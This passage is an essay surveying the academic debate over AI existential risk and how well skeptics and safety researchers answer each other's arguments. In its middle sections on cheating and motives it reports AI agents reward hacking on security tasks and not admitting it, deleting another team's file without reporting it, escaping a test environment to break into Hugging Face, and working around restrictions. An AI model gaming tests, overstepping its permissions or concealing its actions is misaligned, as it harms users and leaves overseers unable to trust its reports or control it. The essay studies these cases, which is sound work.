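In their joint statement, the two teams said they were developing measures to distinguish their two futures in advance. Further benchmark gains would do little to distinguish them, since both teams predicted such gains. Blind review of open-ended research would be more useful. If reviewers accepted AI agents' papers as often as those of good human researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their main evidence that AI cannot yet automate research. A system that learned unfamiliar jobs from a few examples, as a person does, would count against their claim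 about slow feedback. Repeated failures on both tests, despite much more computing power and higher benchmark scores, would count against "AI 2027".

An intermediate result is quite possible. The same reader of the joint statement imagined that by 2027 AI might do 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the ideas. Even if AI did 70 percent of the work instantly, the remaining 30 percent would limit research to about 3.3 times its former speed. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the human bottleneck as support for their view, and the other team could cite three years of progress in one. The teams would then have to watch whether software progress kept accelerating without a matching increase in computing power. If it did, the returns to research would be outweighing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as an intelligence explosion requires.

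The automated coder is a useful test because its forecast arrival has a date. If leading companies still preferred their human engineers to AI in 2032, Kokotajlo's median would have been about four years too early. But since August 2026 his team has conditioned its forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments adopt the slowdown he recommends, a late arrival would no longer count against the forecast.

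## Where the sides part on motives, and the evidence from behavior

An AI system could know exactly what people want and still do something else. Skeptics tend to think this is unlikely in a very intelligent system, while many safety researchers consider it the central danger. Evidence about the speed of progress cannot resolve this disagreement, because benchmarks and growth rates measure a system's abilities rather than its motives.

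### Mitchell's argument against Russell

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell warned about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, answered that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain the machine. She expects any machine that matches human intelligence to develop its objectives along with its other abilities as it lives among people, so engineers could not simply insert them. She wrote that she believed this but could not prove it.

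Mitchell drew on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and guessed that it might not. A person's neurons perform elaborate calculations, but the person cannot use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise lose the speed and precision that make superintelligence seem frightening. Later systems count against this guess, since a language model that can run code adds as fast as its computer does. But arithmetic is very different from values, so her main claim could still be true.

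Mitchell and Russell debated the danger on a podcast in February 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that used up the world's energy to finish a simple chore would lack common sense that people have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman. Russell cited King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and family as a result. As the Computing Community Consortium summarized his point, an AI system with one fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, treats the rest of the world as if it did not matter.

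The Midas story illustrates the danger of a fixed objective, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection that an intelligent machine wouldn't be so literal. Russell had given a better answer shortly before her op-ed, in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but if its objective left them out, they "are none of its concern." He added that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

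Mitchell's argument depends on a further claim, that a machine intelligent enough to understand people's values would also come to share them. A burglar can understand a "Keep out" sign and still break in. Better comprehension would help a machine that misunderstands an instruction, but not one that understands it and has other aims.

Her claim is more interesting as a prediction about how minds develop than as a definition. If she simply refused to call any machine intelligent unless it had good values, a powerful machine with bad values would still be possible under another name. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she wrote in 2022 that a generally intelligent system's goals would probably have to come from its own social and cultural upbringing. Russell's car does not refute this, because she would not call a machine generally intelligent if someone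 types in its destination. Today's language models are somewhere between their two pictures, since they learn from an enormous record of human culture and developers then adjust their behavior with rewards.

### Whether the argument for risk uses two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the same disagreement more formally in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which resembles ours but exceeds it, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental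 intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind superior to ours in every way should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they only evaluate moves in the game.

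To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think more broadly. It might realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine able to take over the world would need the general's broad judgment, and they see no principled reason why it could not apply that judgment to its own final goal.

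The mathematician Olle Häggström answered two months later in a draft paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could have all of these thoughts. A machine built to make paperclips could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would need a standard for "better", and while it was deciding, that standard would still be the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it had.

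Häggström describes one exception. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine will then give up its original goal, because doing so produces the most paperclips. Even this change of goal is instrumental, and he concludes that the instrumental notion of intelligence is enough for the argument for risk.

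The reply repairs the logic of the argument, but it assumes a machine with a single, stable final goal. People usually have several goals and use some of them to criticize others. A machine trained on human writing might do the same, which would give it a basis for rejecting paperclips. Häggström has shown that a superintelligent machine with a terrible goal is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that inferring the second claim from the first exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

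### What each side conceded

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular because it assumes the combination is false. He doubts the Tall Order but thinks nobody can rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk. If the risk were 10 percent without the Tall Order and zero with it, a reader who gave the Tall Order a 30 percent chance of being true would put the overall risk at 7 percent.

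The Tall Order might not save humanity either. If the objectively best outcome were the greatest possible pleasure, a moral machine might replace human brains with matter that felt more pleasure.

Müller and Cannon concede that an AI system might see that its goals were wrong and have no motivation to change them, but they object that this would be a new premise that needs its own defense, and that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They also accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have made a mistake.

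Häggström commented on drafts of their paper, and Müller gave him comments on the reply. No rejoinder appears to have been published by December 2026. Cannon posted the paper on a forum popular with safety researchers, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and he and Müller answered comments there. They accepted that the case for risk might need only the premise that AI *could* escape control, which would change the argument's structure. They also maintained that, under their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot even consider certain moral ideas. A commenter replied that an agent can consider any idea without being moved by it.

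Leonard Dung later developed that reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in *Analysis*. He describes amoralists, people who may write excellent ethics papers and give others sound moral advice but feel no desire to follow it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. In a 2020 survey, 41 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward a view of this kind. Dung points out that this view concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine stated that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Even if they were right, the machine would still have killed everyone, so the Tall Order requires something stronger.

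Dung allows that the ability to handle a wide range of real tasks might develop only under certain rewards, even though developers can train a system to play a video game for almost any reward. He cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that sensitivity to moral considerations and sensitivity to evidence develop together, so that removing one would impair the other. This idea is close to Mitchell's view, and researchers can test it, whereas they cannot test a definition of intelligence.

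### Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o

Thorstad applies a similar idea to language models. Older AI systems often went wrong because developers had to express a goal as a crude formula. One experimental agent, rewarded when no unwatered tomatoes were visible, learned to put a bucket over its head. In his June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues that developers need not give a superintelligent system its goals this way, since language models already show considerable moral understanding. He also argues that systems, like people, have fewer ways to learn the wrong goal when they are trained in a wide range of situations.

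Thorstad tried the idea on one of Russell's examples, in which an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumors to test treatments on them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused and replied that its aim was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening any chests, the mistake that a much simpler agent had made.

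*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) offers broader evidence of the same kind by comparing language models' answers with the choices machines make in science fiction. It finds that the models agree closely with people and seldom with the fictional machines. It concludes that general intelligence naturally brings common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely.

These answers are good evidence against the danger of a machine that takes its instructions too literally. They are little evidence against the danger of a machine with aims of its own, because it would have good reason to give the same answers. If 99 percent of well-meaning systems and 99 percent of deceptive ones would refuse to spread tumors, a refusal would not change the odds that a system is deceptive. Thorstad himself notes in the same paper that a system planning to disempower people would gain nothing by announcing it.

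Even an honest answer from GPT-4o would be only a prediction, and nothing was at stake beyond the next few sentences. Not all philosophers who study moral understanding in language models find it reassuring. Thorstad cites Simon Goldstein, who wrote on the subject with Kirk-Giannini, but Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne argue in a reply to critics that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

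### What agents do when they can cheat

A better test gives an agent real tools and a chance to cheat by getting a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

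In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether models still cheat when told not to. He gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated 33 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about motives, since a model might not have known that a shortcut was forbidden. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an instruction meant to stop them.

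A clear rule, combined with a threat of failure, removed about three-quarters of the cheating. Thorstad could cite that as evidence that models usually do what people want once they know what it is. But the threat also made cheating less useful, and the experiment cannot show how much of the drop it caused. The remaining cheating is harder for him to explain, because the models had been told the rule plainly.

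The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives results for several models.

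| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater capability does not inevitably bring more cheating. That fits Thorstad's expectation but doesn't confirm his explanation, because developers also train models specifically not to cheat, and these figures don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of a broader moral understanding. A cheating rate of 0.8 percent is also not negligible for a system in constant use. An agent with that rate has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

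The rates also depend on how well researchers detect cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, cautions that its counts come from its current detection tool, which may miss cases.

Agents have also overstepped outside ordinary test tasks. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal.

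### From cheating to motives

This record shows that a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Mitchell can answer that today's models are not generally intelligent in her sense, so the record does not refute her. But if systems without general intelligence can already break into another company's computers, her argument is no reason to think we are safe from them.

It is harder to say whether these agents have motives at all. An agent may cheat out of something like habit, repeating moves that training happened to reward. An agent with a goal would look for another route when its first was blocked. Kouremetis found some sign of this, because under stricter instructions the remaining cheating shifted from one forbidden method toward another. Even so, the agents were using forbidden means to pursue the goal people had given them, a passing score. Nothing in these results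 suggests that they wanted power for its own sake.

Thorstad's standard is much higher. The argument he criticizes requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Deleting a colleague's file falls far short of that. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five of them it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR also judges that agents have shown nothing close to the abilities a rogue system would need to survive a determined effort to shut it down. Thorstad can therefore still maintain that no known case comes close to the misalignment the argument requires. His supporting remark that many of the examples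 involve very simple systems is less convincing since the break-in at Hugging Face, which came a month after his paper.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small offenses may predict large ones. But an office worker who takes pens home may never embezzle, and a careful embezzler may avoid petty theft. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives the inference some support. According to InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. Low rates of cheating are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave well out of concern for people or because it suspects that someone is watching.

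### What would move each side

An experiment could help separate these explanations by making a shortcut equally easy in two tasks and changing only whether it harms someone. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut in 8 percent of runs when nobody loses anything, but in 0.1 percent when it would destroy a stranger's work. The stranger's loss would seem to matter to the agent, as Thorstad expects. If the rate were 8 percent in both tasks and the agent could describe the harm accurately, the agent would understand the harm but give it no weight. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment when the agent had no reason to think anyone was watching.

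Thorstad would have reason to change his mind if capable systems knowingly accepted serious harm to people for a small gain, and kept going after someone told them to stop. Safety researchers would have reason to worry less if cheating kept falling as models improved, at every company and in kinds of tasks where no developer had trained against it. A system hiding its aims could still pass such tests, so researchers would also want evidence from inside the models.

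Researchers could test Mitchell's prediction by comparing how often models cheat with how well they do on her group's tests of understanding. If the models that did better also cheated less, even when all had similar training against cheating, that would support her view that understanding and values develop together. If a model passed all of the tests and cheated as often as the others, she would have to give up either that view or the tests.

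## How the published exchange fares on the four standards

New evidence about speed or motives can change people's minds only if they read and answer it. The best organized published exchange on AI risk is also one of the oldest, beginning with Chalmers's 2010 article defending the singularity hypothesis.

### Chalmers and his 26 commentators

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 commentaries on it, including Hutter's, and a reply by Chalmers in 2012. The commentators included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and a neuroscientist. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen commentaries were sympathetic to the idea of a singularity and about ten were skeptical.

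Chalmers divided his argument into three premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false: human-level AI will arrive within centuries, it will lead to AI above the human level, and that will lead to AI far above it. He judged that this had worked only partly. Of the seven commentators he considered wholehearted skeptics, he thought three engaged with his arguments in detail and four did not really engage with them. Because he was judging his own critics, a neutral reader might judge them less harshly.

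Chalmers's reply shows that a published exchange can both clarify an argument and change it. McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require each generation to improve by at least a fixed amount, so McDermott needed a reason to think that such improvements would stop. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had pointed out that intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and that we would find ourselves on one of them however rare they were. Our own existence is then weak evidence that engineers could produce intelligence by artificial evolution. In response, Chalmers gave this argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation. He counted both Bostrom and Shulman as sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, so useful criticism can come from allies too.

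None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems can design correspondingly more intelligent successors. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and he called the omission a mild disappointment. Walsh later explained in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) how improvement could continue forever and still amount to little. If each generation gains only half as much as the one before, the system will never more than double its intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) answered Walsh argument by argument, but on this point it quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of Chalmers's commentators, who agrees that diminishing returns set in quickly. Thorstad published a detailed criticism of the proportionality thesis in November 2022, ten years after Chalmers had asked for one.

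### Four exchanges compared

The table applies Longino's standards to the exchanges over self-improvement, power-seeking, normal technology and understanding. The numbers are grades for uptake, from 0 (the other side ignores the criticism) to 4 (the criticism leads to a revision or a rejoinder). They cover papers, essays and signed posts, but not interviews or comment threads.

| Exchange | Public forums | Reply to the skeptics | Skeptics' answer to the other side | Shared standards | Equality of authority |
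|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Partly: the critique is in a journal, the reply is a draft | 3: a growth model allows for ideas getting harder to find | 0: no answer in print so far | Partly: similar data, but different versions of the hypothesis | Partly: few people took part, and several share a model |
| Power-seeking | Met: journals, a conference and working papers | 3: Tarsney models what random agents would choose | 0: Thorstad's 2026 paper omits Tarsney's reply | Met: both sides accept the proofs and dispute their relevance | Met: the argument turned on proofs, not on anyone's position |
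| Normal technology | Partly: essays and blog posts, but no journal | 4: Alexander's team replied, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave a rejoinder | 4: self-improvement became a stated exception to their thesis | Partly: the sides measured adoption differently | Partly: six writers spoke for two large camps |
| Understanding | Met: journals and public papers | 4: Webb's team ran new tests, and Lewis and Mitchell gave a rejoinder | 3: Lewis and Mitchell tested the counting explanation | Met: both sides accept experiments as evidence | Partly: no safety researchers took part |

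Thorstad receives both zeros, but the one on power-seeking is more serious. He has published nothing new on self-improvement since the reply appeared in July 2025, and he may still respond. On power-seeking, he returned to the same claim in June 2026 but left out a reply that he had commented on before its publication, which is a fault under Longino's rule for critics.

The exchange over normal technology, which scored 4 on two of the standards, was never published in a journal. Journal publication might have slowed the writers down, but reviewers might also have caught the misdirected argument about evolution in the reply from Alexander's team.

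Safety research has few formal venues of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias, with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers all came from two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to safety, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. A skeptic who wants safety researchers to review a critique of their field therefore has no obvious place to submit it. Philosophy journals have partly filled the gap by publishing Thorstad and Gallow.

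Shared standards worked best where both sides could refer to the same proof or test result. Nobody in the power-seeking exchange disputes Turner's proof, and nobody in the exchange about analogies disputes that GPT-4 did worse when the gap in the grid moved. In the argument over normal technology, however, the two sides' surveys of doctors measured different things, so for a while each side refuted a claim the other had not made.

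### How long the answers took

| Publication | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon on orthogonality, 2021 | Häggström's draft | 2 months |
| "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", April 2025 | Joint statement, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Walsh on the singularity, February 2016 | *The Singularity May Be Near*, June 2017 | 16 months |
| Chalmers's article, 2010 | 26 commentaries and his reply, by 2012 | About 2 years |
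| Thorstad's working paper, November 2022 | *Rebooting the Singularity*, July 2025 | 32 months |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Thorstad's working paper, November 2022 | 8 years |

Skeptics have been as slow to respond as their opponents. Thorstad waited 32 months for a full reply, but his own critique came eight years after Bostrom's work and twelve years after Chalmers's.

Journal publication accounts for some of the delay. Thorstad's article appeared online in May 2024, 18 months after the working paper, and the reply followed 14 months later. But Davidson had commented on an early draft, so he could have started a reply before the journal version appeared. *Rebooting the Singularity* has still not appeared in a journal after 17 months.

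How much a delay matters depends on the kind of argument. Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find was as relevant in 2025 as in 2022, because it concerns a general pattern in research. Evidence about particular AI systems goes out of date much faster. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that the boost AI gives to programming doubles every five months. A quantity growing at that rate would double once in the time it took to produce the joint statement and six times while Thorstad waited for his reply.

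### Signs that the exchange works

Participants have often identified and answered the premise their opponent's argument depends on. Thorstad argued that research gets harder, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied by stating the condition under which progress accelerates anyway. Webb and colleagues attributed the models' failures to difficulty with counting, and Lewis and Mitchell tested that explanation. Both replies narrowed the dispute to a question that further evidence could settle.

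They have also admitted errors when nobody could have forced them to. Turner conceded a point to Ngo that undercut the paper he was best known for, and Kirk-Giannini publicly accepted a reader's numerical corrections.

Opponents also help one another. Müller and Häggström commented on each other's drafts, Davidson commented on Thorstad's, and Thorstad commented on Tarsney's. The Global Priorities Institute, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list among the organizations whose work represents AI safety, issued both Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis and a plain-language summary of it, Harris's *Summary*. The institute would have been unlikely to publicize the critique if it wanted to protect a belief in the singularity.

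Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, who were more divided than an outsider might suppose. The interviewer asked them what big mistakes their community had made and told them to answer from their own views instead of deferring to others. Kirk-Giannini has criticized the field's image of itself while defending one of its central hypotheses. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the way safety researchers talk about their field conflicts with the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is safety research. If the simple view is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's work on resilience is safety research, and some of the dispute is within one field.

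### Signs that it falls short

The same few people write most of the replies. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote the answer to Thorstad on self-improvement and the survey that answers Gallow on power-seeking. Thorstad is the main critic in both exchanges. If either moved to another subject, two of the four exchanges would lose a main participant. A small group can also come to rely on familiar objections that a newcomer would question.

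Much of the work remains in draft, including Thorstad's papers on power-seeking, as is common throughout AI research. Bucknell University's essay on preprints describes how researchers wrote dozens of papers building on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, months before *Nature* published the original paper in September 2025. Relying on drafts is therefore a poor reason to distrust safety research in particular. It still weakens the exchange, because no editor requires researchers to answer a hostile reviewer's objections before they circulate a draft.

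Some critiques discuss outdated AI systems. The skeptical paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) argues that experiments in self-improvement have always brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then leveled off. It discusses OpenAI's o1 and o3, although the company had released GPT-5 four months earlier. In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad put questions about curing cancer to GPT-4o. Safety writers also use outdated examples. Häggström's 2021 paperclip machine, with its one fixed goal, poorly represents today's language models.

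Other writers cite the dispute without joining it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* appeared in November 2026, sixteen months after the reply to Thorstad. Its survey of critiques of the intelligence explosion mentions Thorstad in one sentence with two other skeptics, who argue that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported premises" or on doubtful ideas about what intelligence would achieve. The survey cites Chalmers on the other side but not the reply. A reader would learn that critics exist, but not that anyone had answered them or where the argument now stands. This rates little better than a 1 on the uptake scale.

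AI companies are mostly absent from the published exchange. The replies to Thorstad, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, came from university philosophers, a small research organization and the AI Futures Project. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests one reason. A former OpenAI employee told the magazine that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigor. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Another account in the article describes a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If this is typical, the public record lacks evidence that safety researchers would want to cite and answers that skeptics would want to read.

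Independent researchers have different reasons for staying out of journals. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in traditional venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. The last two are practical problems, but the first conflicts with Longino's case for outside criticism.

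Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, made the case for speed in the same article. He pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The delays in the table are much longer than three months, so conference review cannot explain most of them.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also a leading funder of AI safety. The criticism that the field is insular therefore came from within the community it describes. One reader who responded in Transformer agreed and added that safety researchers have not learned to explain their work to outsiders.

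### Measuring insularity

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats safety research as the work of a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and write papers for the same forums. If most researchers enter the field this way, they may adopt its background assumptions before they meet anyone who doubts them.

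A reader posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of those forums. The post drew three comments, none of which addressed the claim about the community. One person found the text hard to read and could not see its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and a third comment proposed better formatting for abstracts. One thread proves little, but this lack of engagement would be expected if the paper's claim were right.

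Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry. The issue's editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, moving safety research from forums into those publications would make it narrow in a different way.

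In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics researchers. They classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent of theirs with other ethics researchers. About 5 percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the groups, so the link depends on a few people.

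A more hopeful figure from the same data is that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had written something that matched keywords from both fields. The test is loose, since a single keyword could be enough, but the result suggests that many researchers know something about the other side's subject even if they seldom work with its members.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, maps who wrote with whom in the safety field, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The three institutions with the most papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but their researchers wrote mostly with colleagues at the same company. Universities were more central to the network, and people who had worked in more than one kind of institution kept it connected.

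The students, who came from outside the field, published their draft results on a forum and asked for corrections. Commenters from within the field objected that 200 papers were too few, since one training program alone had contributed to about 185, and that the students had chosen papers already regarded as classics. One suggested that universities might look central only because nonprofit programs borrow university staff as mentors. The students agreed that this was possible and promised to check.

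None of these studies measures exactly what Longino's standards require. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because a citation is an ambiguous signal, and the students made the same choice. But people who criticize each other in print seldom write papers together, so a map of co-authorship could make a field look divided even if its members often debate each other. Ethics researchers are also a different group from the academic skeptics, although both question the attention that extreme risks receive. A better study would record whether the replies to each published critique address its premises.

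Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish attempts to discredit the other side, refusals to engage, polite coexistence in which each group states its priorities and avoids hard questions, and "critical bridging", in which people map their disagreements while looking for shared problems. The joint statement of November 2025 is a clear example of bridging because it records where its writers disagree as well as where they agree. The November 2026 survey that lists Chalmers beside his critics is closer to coexistence.

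### Which criticism requires an answer

Longino says that a community must answer criticism of its goals, but also that it needs to answer only criticism that is relevant to those goals. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, points out that these principles conflict when someone thinks a community is pursuing the wrong goals. Some feminist economists, for example, want economics to study everything people need to live, including unpaid care, instead of concentrating on rational choice. Lari found that mainstream economics journals hardly ever mentioned a prominently published 1995 paper that challenged the usual definition of the subject. Economists should have replied to it under the first principle but were free to ignore it under the second.

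Lari resolves the conflict by separating two discussions. When researchers discuss methods and evidence, they take their field's goals for granted and may set aside criticism that does not bear on those goals. When they discuss what the field is for, the goals themselves are in question, and a critic deserves a reply if they appeal to broader purposes of science that the community cannot reasonably reject.

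Thorstad has made both kinds of criticism. His argument about growth concerns evidence, so anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should answer it. His complaint that charitable money has moved from global health to AI is about goals. A paper on takeoff speeds can fairly ignore this complaint, but the field as a whole cannot, because many of its funders say they want to do as much good as possible.

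Chalmers answered an early version of this complaint. McDermott had written that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics than the singularity, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He thought even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. That was a good answer in 2012, but it doesn't justify present spending. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Thorstad asks whether the last of those millions does more good there than it would elsewhere, and a case for the first hundred researchers doesn't answer that question.

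Skeptics face a similar question from Alexander's team, which objects that Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look beyond the next few decades. Writers may choose what period their essay covers, but this one advises governments, whose responsibilities extend beyond that period.

### Whether uptake can exclude anyone

Some philosophers would use the uptake standard to exclude people who argue in bad faith. Hicks considers a common proposal to exclude researchers who attribute racial inequalities to genes, on the grounds that they ignore their critics. Hicks doubts this would work, because the researchers could dispute which studies a reviewer counted and how the reviewer defined uptake. They also accuse their opponents of refusing to answer, and say that mainstream journals treat their work as taboo, although those journals have regularly published it.

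The grades for the AI exchanges are open to the same challenge. If comment threads counted, Gallow's answers to safety researchers would raise the skeptics' 0 on power-seeking to at least a 3. Thorstad's podcast remarks on the weak singularity hypothesis might raise his other 0 to a 2. If only journal articles counted, the reply on self-improvement would fall from 3 to 0, and the whole exchange over normal technology would be excluded. A partisan of either side could choose the rule that suited them. The grades for the exchange over understanding depend less on this choice, because each step is a paper with data.

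Hicks's deeper objection is that uptake "misses the point" in such cases. A racist scientist who patiently answered every critic would pass the test, and Hicks thinks the reason to exclude that scientist is moral. Nothing in the four AI exchanges resembles the views Hicks has in mind, but the distinction between answering critics and acting morally also applies to suspicions about motives. An AI company might answer every objection carefully because good answers help it sell its products. Someone who thinks the company is acting wrongly has to argue that directly, since its grade for uptake would neither prove nor refute the charge.

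### Meeting the standards and still being wrong

*Inclusion and Objectivity* (2001) argues that Longino tries and fails to keep the ordinary realist idea of science, on which a community can be proved wrong about the world even when its members agree. The joint statement shows why this matters. Its writers came from opposite sides and reached the highest grade for uptake, yet their shared forecast about scientific discovery soon failed in mathematics. Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies because opponents share fewer assumptions, but the assumptions they do share can still be false.

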